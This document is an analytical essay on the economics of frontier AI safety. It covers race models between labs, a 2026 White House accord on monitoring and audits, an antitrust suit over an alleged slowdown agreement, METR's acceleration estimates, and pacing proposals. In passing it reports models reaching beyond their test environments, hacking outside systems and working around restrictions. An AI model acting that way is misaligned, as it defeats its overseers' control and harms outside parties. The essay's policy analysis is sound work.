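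*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own, so it does not make every sacrifice depend on what its rivals do. Still, rivals have so far copied cheap safety practices more readily than expensive ones.

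### Damage larger than a company's assets

Markets reward companies for precautions that benefit their paying customers. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company responsible, and that harm is an externality. Courts can correct for some externalities by making companies pay for the damage they cause. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not cover the damage it might cause.

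If a company with $200 billion in assets sells a product that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion. But the company can lose at most $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. A $5 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them. Raising the legal penalty would not help, because the company would already lose everything it has if the damage occurred.

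Compulsory insurance can solve this problem for smaller risks. For example, car insurers must pay for accidents, so they charge careless drivers more before any accident happens. But insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic's prospectus warns, and nobody could make a claim after human extinction.

The people who run AI companies would be among the victims of such a disaster, which gives them a non-financial reason for caution, though a weaker one than society has. A chief executive who values his own life and his family's may still accept a risk that eight billion other people would refuse, particularly if he expects a rival to take it anyway.

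### A race between two companies

Even a company that would lose everything in a disaster may cut its precautions when it has a rival. Two companies compete for a prize of 100, such as leadership of a market. If both are careful, each wins half the time and expects 50. A company that cuts precautions moves faster, and if it is the only one to do so, its chance of winning rises to 70%. Each company that cuts also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a shared disaster, after which neither receives anything. A lone cutter therefore expects

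0.95 × 0.7 × 100 = 66.5

and its careful rival expects 28.5. If both cut, each again wins half the time, and the risk of disaster is 10%, so each expects 45.

| One company's expected profit | Rival is careful | Rival cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 50 | 28.5 |
| If it cuts precautions | 66.5 | 45 |

Cutting brings a company 16.5 more whatever its rival does, so both companies cut, and each ends up with 45 instead of 50. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. The table also leaves out the harm the disaster would do to everyone else.

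Raising the risk of disaster barely discourages companies from cutting precautions. Each company would still cut them if that added 28 percentage points of risk instead of 5, and the two together would then face a 56% chance of disaster. Reducing the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions works much better. If cutting them raised a company's chance of winning only from 50% to 52%, a lone cutter would expect 49.4 instead of the 50 it would expect by staying careful, so both companies would stay careful. A low safety tax can therefore make the fourth premise true even in a race.

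Outside rewards and penalties can also change the result if they are worth more than 16.5. A race to the top would have to bring a careful company that much in extra recruits and customers. A court could instead fine a company whose cuts had caused a disaster. Since a company's own cuts cause one only 5% of the time, the fine would have to exceed

16.5 ÷ 0.05 = 330

which is more than three times the prize, and a company with assets of 200 could not pay it. A regulator that charged 17 for cutting precautions, whether or not a disaster followed, would get the same result from a much smaller payment. It would need inspectors who could tell when a company had cut them.

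Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model has the same basic logic. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. The model's results depend on the great value of finishing first and on the assumption that each team makes its decision only once, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Adding teams can increase the danger. Surprisingly, better information about the teams' progress can too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to hurry.

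*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen and colleagues, is the source of the first section's formula for safety and also examines how the price of computing power affects safety. When similar developers compete, a higher price makes them safer only if performance responds more strongly to extra computing than safety does. Suppose the price doubles and every developer buys half as much. If performance is proportional to computing, it falls by half. If the output of safety work grows with the square root of computing, it falls by only 29%, which leaves about 40% more safety work for each unit of performance. If safety instead responded more strongly than performance, raising the price with a tax on chips would make developers less safe. A government would therefore need to know how safety scales with computing before it could use chip prices to improve safety, and the previous section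 showed how uncertain that is.

### When rivals slow down unaided

Real companies can change course when they see what a rival is doing, and they have future profits to protect. Suppose the two companies compete for a new prize of 100 every year, a disaster would end all later prizes, and each company values a profit next year at 90% of the same profit this year. The table shows the total value of one company's profits if both stick to their choices.

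| Yearly disaster risk added by each cutter | 2 points | 5 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Cuts while rival is careful | 581 | 459 | 253 |
| Careful while rival cuts | 249 | 197 | 109 |
| Both cut | 353 | 237 | 95 |

At 2 points of risk, a company still does better by cutting safety, whatever its rival does. At 15 points, it does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, because cutting would put too much future value at risk. At 5 points, its best choice is to match its rival, so two companies will both stay careful if they trust each other. Without that trust, both will cut safety and lose more than half of the value.

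Fudenberg and Koh prove that a similar pattern holds in a much richer model. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no risk as long as safety research can handle the more capable of the two companies' systems. Once that system gets ahead of what safety research can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

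When the risk is low enough, the only stable outcome is for both companies to race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. In the pacing outcome, a company that falls behind races to catch up, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe point, then stops and waits. A lead therefore benefits a company less than it would if its rival did not advance.

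Two competing companies can both benefit from slowing down to the speed of safety research. Suppose that speed is half their own top speed, and that their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and 5% if both slow down. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both are better off slowing down if the risk of disaster is constant and above 5% a year. Slowing down is also more attractive if the companies are more patient or safety research is faster. But even when safety research is nearly as fast as the companies' top speed, they could still end up racing at some levels of risk.

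This is the best formal support for the fourth premise, since nobody forces these companies to slow down. It depends on the companies being able to see each other's progress. If a company can hide a new system before releasing it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use models internally before they release them. Information about a rival's progress therefore has the opposite effect from that in the 2016 model, because here a company can use it to respond.

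The result also holds only if a disaster would destroy the companies' own profits. A company would have less reason to slow down if a disaster mostly harmed other people and left its business intact. The model has only two companies, both of which understand the risk. If one company thought the risk was negligible, the other could not rely on it to stop.

### The prize and the shared risk

Gan (2026) reports less encouraging results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which studies three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Reaching that last stage early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

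A company slows down by another month only if the delay reduces the total risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and calculates it as

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies and r is the discount rate, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. The second part of the formula describes the contest: κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. The industry as a whole would count all of the risk instead of a third of it, and it would gain nothing from one member beating another.

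| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If only one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it applied to all three. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, since each would gain by breaking it.

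Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh here mainly because their models let companies do different things. In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace and never reacts, so a company that breaks a promise loses nothing when its rivals find out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond at once. Real AI companies are somewhere in between, because they notice a rival's new product immediately but may not learn for months what the rival is training.

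The 75% and 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. Gan also infers the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing companies would spend half of their computing on research and working out how strong the contest must be to explain that. The finding that commercial rivalry accounts for most of the problem therefore follows partly from that assumption. In the 75% scenario, rivalry accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, and 39% if Gan removes it second. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest would lead companies to spend half of their computing on research.

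In Gan's model, companies also earn no profit from serving customers before the race ends, whereas real companies need that revenue to pay for their leases. A company that moves computing from customers to research loses sales immediately, so the model probably overstates how hard companies would race. It also leaves out most of the market rewards that Tsoy describes.

The contest would also end if every company published its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work private. Foreign rivals could also use the published research, and so could criminals if it included dangerous models.

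### The White House accord

The largest test so far of what rivals will agree to is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It followed reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies promised four kinds of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

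- monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reports.

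Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

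Amodei can reasonably count the accord as support for the race to the top, because Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators. The accord shows that six fierce competitors will publicly accept the same modest burdens, but not whether they would accept large ones, since it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

Gan therefore expects that it won't slow the race. Audits might still lead companies to put more into safety. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. That is a substantial drop, but the added safety would also lead the companies to go faster, raising capability research to 75% of their computing. If they kept safety research at 25% and followed a common rule on pace, the chance would be about 4%.

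The accord does not require companies to publish the audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, publishing the audits' findings about unreleased AI models could help rivals trust one another enough to slow down. Private audits can help a company find its own faults, but its competitors will not learn from them whether it is racing.

Warnings also don't always change what a company does. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If he meant that shareholders might make such decisions harder, he trusted market incentives less than Huang did.

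### Who chooses the precautions

The race models treat safety as a single quantity that a company can increase or decrease. Redwood Research makes the same simplification when it describes a company as having a safety budget. It considers the idea useful in some cases, such as when a developer fully understands the risk but feels rushed, perhaps because a rival it considers dangerous is a year behind. This developer will pick the precautions that remove the most risk for each unit of usefulness it gives up. A larger lead makes it safer because it can accept more delay.

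The idea also works when a developer cares less about the risk but must keep its safety-minded staff. Suppose valuable engineers threaten to leave unless the company does more about safety, and the company is willing to give up 5 units of usefulness to keep them. Because the engineers know the systems, they can ask for the most effective measures that reduce usefulness by that amount and check that the company carries them out. This is a stronger form of Amodei's recruiting effect because the staff choose the precautions as well as demand them.

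As noted in the first section, the idea fails when the company is trying to satisfy people who know less or want something else. Outside assessors must defend their conclusions to an audience, so they will concentrate on what they can demonstrate. Legislators must choose measures in advance, prefer ones inspectors can verify, and face lobbying over the details. Employees may press for whatever they have read about.

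As in the first section's example, a company can end up accepting a long delay because outsiders can verify it, and get less safety than a cheap filter would have provided. More pressure might only lengthen the delay. The fourth premise would then be true in that the company had paid for safety, but most of the risk would remain.

The accord's auditors could find faults that the company had missed or preferred to ignore, if they have full access and expert staff. Otherwise, they may only confirm that the company has followed its own procedures. Redwood Research recommends putting more work into precautions that function even when the company isn't sincere about them, and asking for specific measures rather than more safety in general. It favours methods of controlling AI systems partly because outsiders can test them more reliably than they can test whether a system has the right goals.

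### An alleged agreement to slow down

In the two-company race, both companies would earn more if they agreed to be careful, but such an agreement between competitors may be illegal. On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

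The plaintiffs' evidence consists largely of public statements. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in support the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several AI companies signed in July, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The court must decide whether the executives only endorsed the idea in public or also agreed on what each company would do.

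Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

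A serious argument for the suit is that competitors who are allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use safety as cover for selling worse ones at higher prices. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government action on pacing similarly worry that it would mainly protect established companies and their profits. But the plaintiffs' alternative, individual accountability, leaves companies in the same situation as the two-company race, where each company decides alone and both cut safety.

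The harm to subscribers is also uncertain. In Gan's model, companies that use less computing power for research have more left to serve customers, so subscribers would wait longer for better models but could use the current ones more. Gan does not conclude that customers would gain overall, because the analysis does not include prices. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The accord raises a similar legal question because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

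Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. A law that set the pace for everyone would make a private agreement unnecessary, and the plaintiffs say they would not object to companies asking for such a law. But Trump has rejected calls for such regulation, and Fortune reports that he has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

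## Does commercial growth help safety research or outrun it?

Even at a company that wants to pay for safety research, that research competes with the commercial business for computing power, staff and time. Commercial growth also supplies more computing power and staff. Whether growth makes AI safer therefore depends on how companies divide these gains and on whether safety research can use extra resources as effectively as capability research can.

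### What growth contributes

Revenue pays for safety researchers and the chips they use. At Anthropic, safety work used about 6% of research computing in one week of 2026, according to company figures cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). If half of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to research, a 6% share would be about $270 million. A research institute without customers would struggle to match that.

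A large company can also move skilled people into safety work. Anthropic recently transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capability researchers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Nobody could observe an agent working around a restriction, as Claude models did in 2026, until agents were capable of it.

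Finally, capable AI can do some of the safety research itself. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, thinks this is vital because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week, so human attention has become the bottleneck. This is especially serious for safety research, because people have to decide whether to trust results from a system whose own trustworthiness is in question.

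### What growth takes away

The revenue that funds safety research also funds capability research, usually much more of it. In Gan's standard case, a laboratory uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. If its computing power grows and these shares stay the same, each extra unit for safety research comes with ten for capability research.

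This would matter less if safety research gained ten times as much from each unit of computing power, but Gan's standard case is closer to the opposite. In it, capability research speeds up as computing power grows, while safety learning depends only on safety's share of the total. If computing power doubles every six months, the capacity for capability research doubles every year, even before better models speed it up further, but safety researchers learn no faster unless their share rises. This assumption may be too pessimistic, and Gan also tests versions in which safety learning grows with computing power.

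Some capability researchers defend their work by saying that it helps alignment more than it advances capability. Nate Soares thinks this defence usually fails because it doesn't account for how long some research takes. In his example, aligning a highly capable general AI requires 1,000 person-years of work. Of that work, 900 person-years divide into five-year projects that many people can do in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If such an AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings the AI two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year problems, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

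Soares expects theoretical work to be hard to divide among many people, unlike observing how models behave, which thousands can do at once. He suggests that Albert Einstein's general relativity needed someone to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic concepts, and that some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with the old ideas and finds better ones.

His numbers are invented, and the history of physics and mathematics is only indirect evidence about alignment. AI might also speed up work on the slow problems. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person could finish a 25-year problem in two and a half years. But if it sped up capability research just as much, the danger would also arrive in a tenth of the time, and safety researchers would be no better off.

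### METR's findings on acceleration

The best evidence on the speed of capability research comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

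The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

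Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the current acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica warns that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. If safety research contains fewer such tasks, AI probably helps it less, as Cotton-Barratt fears.

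Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions protect Anthropic's lead, but they may also be good for safety, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would help other developers go faster.

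The redactions make readers rely more on Anthropic's summaries, and one of those was too reassuring. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said that it meets its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

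### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

If capability research is advancing faster than safety research, one remedy is to give safety research a larger share of the computing power. Gan asks whether that share should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers one laboratory and a regulator who decides how the laboratory divides its computing power. The modeled period begins when AI can automate programming and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, with the standard 50–5–45 division, this period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan also used to study competing companies.

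The danger at any moment is

(h + k × v) × e<sup>−S</sup>

where h is the monthly danger of having a system at the current level, v is the speed of progress, k is the danger in each new advance, and S is the safety knowledge accumulated so far. Every increase of about 0.7 in S halves all later danger. If s is the share of computing power spent on safety, the laboratory adds to S at

½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

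times the standard rate. The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as what a company learns from studying models already in use. The square root means that extra computing power helps less and less. Almost tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, makes learning only about 36% faster.

Customers lose services when safety takes their computing power, but they lose the least valuable uses first. Gan therefore lets the value of their services grow with the square root of the computing power they receive. If their share falls from 45% to 35.23%, they lose

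1 − √(35.23 ÷ 45) ≈ 11.5%

of the value of their services during the 18 months. That is equivalent to about two months of average service, or less than 0.4% of what they would receive over five years.

The table shows what this sacrifice buys. The last three rows all cost customers the same in total.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
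| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, at a steady rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Capability research pays, at a steady rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Putting computing power into safety early works better for two reasons. Knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less while the laboratory has fewer chips and weaker models. When customers are paying, the best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety and lowers that share in steps to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

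This supports the compatibility argument, because in Gan's model a modest loss of service cuts risk by 24 percentage points without delaying new capabilities, so the company stays competitive. But the reduction is not nearly enough, since a 51% or even a 14% chance of losing control of AI is still appalling.

### When capability research should pay

Taking computing power from capability research rather than from customers slows the arrival of dangerous systems, which gives researchers more time to learn before each one appears. It also makes the laboratory spend longer at each level of danger, but in the standard case the benefit of the extra learning time is greater. At the steady division in the table's second row, a unit of computing power moved from capability research removes 25% more danger than one moved from customers.

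The disadvantage is that customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for chips, since Gan assumes that capability research is no longer needed once AI surpasses the top experts. If customers can then use all the chips this frees, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay. In that case, the chips for extra safety research should come from the customers' share. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, delay does much less harm, and capability research should give up chips too, as in the table's last row. This applies when the customers' final share is below about 63.5%.

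Capability research also becomes the better source of computing power if customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more. Once they have given up around 30% of their services, capability research is the better source even if they can eventually use every freed chip. The same is true if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the laboratory's computing power, because a small cut then delays progress less.

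Anthropic may be in that position. Gan calculates from the company's prospectus that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Based on the 2026 figure, Anthropic should slow its capability research before it rations customers any further. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so the share spent on research could be below 64%.

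The results depend on several assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as this, slowing capability research would by itself increase the danger, because the longer exposure to risk would outweigh the extra learning. The standard case also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, and that safety knowledge never goes out of date.

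The regulator must also be able to tell safety research from capability research, which is hard because the same work can serve both. Of the unknowns Gan tests, whether safety research also advances capability matters most to the choice of policy.

Soares's objection is more fundamental because it applies to an assumption in Gan's equations, that every bit of knowledge reduces the danger somewhat. If safety depended instead on solving a problem that takes 25 years to solve, learning 36% faster for 18 months would accomplish almost nothing.

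### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic has voluntarily begun to slow down, which set off a dispute about how much time such measures gain. On November 30, Amodei announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the long first stage of training, moving its start from November to January. Anthropic is using the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was too slow.

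Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a shorter version of the 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to require.

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its forecasting model. Lifland reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The waiting periods cause a longer delay if companies apply them to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to calculate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

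| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (for 60–90 days) | 126 days later |

All the AI Futures Project's figures are medians of very wide ranges.

The estimates are small because research continues during the delays. In the six-week delay, Anthropic's capability researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods, so the next model should be better designed when its training begins. During a waiting period, researchers use the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If a new model makes research 10% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would take about 55 days with the new one, so the company loses about five days. If the new model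 made research twice as fast, the company would lose 30 days. These losses add up over successive models, which helps explain how a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by 126 days.

Growing investment also offsets part of any slowdown. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of computing power it spends on capability research finishes 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if its stock of chips were not growing. The delay is shorter because the laboratory does its later work with more chips.

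Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are at most a few months behind. He and Lifland can both be right, because a product released six weeks late may lose customers even if the research behind it has barely slowed. But Anthropic would then lose far more time in the market than everyone else would gain. The delay's main benefit would be a safer and better-protected next model, which the estimate of two to three days does not measure.

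Others doubt that the delay is a sacrifice at all. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a point in its normal cycle when it would be doing other kinds of training anyway. Another cited the transfer of staff to safety work as evidence of a real sacrifice. The transfers are harder to explain as part of the normal cycle, since a researcher who works on safeguards is not improving the next model's capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the whole approach is inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85.

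### Other ways to set the pace

Amodei would also block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to a popular plan of this kind, in which outside auditors must accept a company's safety case before the company uses a model. By the time a model fails the audit, the company may be too close to danger to stop in time. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to approve. They might then approve what companies would have done anyway.

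OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than some alternatives, because a company could build a very capable model that still had high perplexity.

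The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would limit the experiments that continue during a training delay or a waiting period. It would also directly restrict what investors are paying for, so companies would probably resist it more than either of those measures.

### How much time safety needs

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock say that a 60-day waiting period would add only about a third of a year. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, which could add more time.

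He nonetheless rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Lifland wants many years and an international agreement because he doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By giving up that whole lead, the United States could provide close to one more year for safety research, but no American law could provide ten without China's cooperation.

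The pause he wants is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If China were determined to race anyway, the AI Futures Project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

The disagreement is mostly about how long the remaining safety work will take, which neither side can measure. METR's findings support both sides to some extent. If AI can double the speed of capability research, it might also speed up safety research, as Amodei hopes. But faster capability research also leaves less time for safety work. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic makes this time shorter by racing towards superintelligence, because that gives its rivals a reason to race too.

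### The dangers of restraint

Carlsmith supports restraint in principle. If every country complied with a slowdown and governments could start and stop it sensibly, he would expect a wise world to delay superintelligence by several years. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that.

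Real restraint could be much worse. He worries most that an international system would concentrate power. It would need inspectors and a means of enforcement to stop dangerous projects everywhere. If it also let safety research continue on advanced models, a few approved institutions would control the world's most capable AI. Cyber or military attacks on forbidden projects could start a war between great powers.

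An authoritarian government might also sign an agreement and secretly break it, or refuse to sign and catch up while others waited. A badly designed slowdown could provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an overhang, where delayed progress arrives all at once when the slowdown ends. If computing power kept doubling every six months during a two-year halt in training, companies would resume with 16 times as much.

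For these reasons, Carlsmith pictures restraint as safety standards that developers would have to meet at each new level of capability, rather than as a single long pause. Developers would have a realistic way to meet the standards, and alignment research would continue in the meantime. Carlsmith also disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and focus on stopping AI.

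Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks such worries get far too much weight. She argues that slowing AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with slowing it too little, and that people would be very unlikely to forget to restart something so useful. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses water in case they never get warm again. This is a good answer to people who fear losing AI's benefits forever, but it is less convincing against Carlsmith's main worry, because a government that gained control of the world's most advanced AI during a slowdown might never give it up.

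Carlsmith still wants ways of slowing AI to be built now, so that governments can use them if the evidence gets worse. But he accepts that the available forms of restraint may sometimes do more harm than good, even when there is a significant risk of losing control of AI.

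## How much risk would the gains justify?

Neither more safety research nor a slower pace would remove all of the danger from advanced AI. The fifth premise of the compatibility argument is that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, which depends partly on what people would gain. It would be absurd to accept a 1% chance of extinction for better bookkeeping, but some people might accept it for a cure for cancer. Economists study this choice by imagining a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to use a dangerous but highly productive AI.

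### What extra wealth is worth

Weitzman's argument about catastrophes relied on diminishing returns to consumption, meaning that extra money matters less to people who already have more. The same effect limits how much people can benefit from a boom. A person who risks death to get rich stakes everything they already enjoy, including their first and most valuable dollars, for extra dollars worth much less to them.

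A common formula for the welfare u that a person gets from consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup> ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū sets the value of being alive, with death counted as zero. If γ is exactly 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the second term. The formula assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that rich and poor people are equally reluctant to gamble a given percentage of their consumption.

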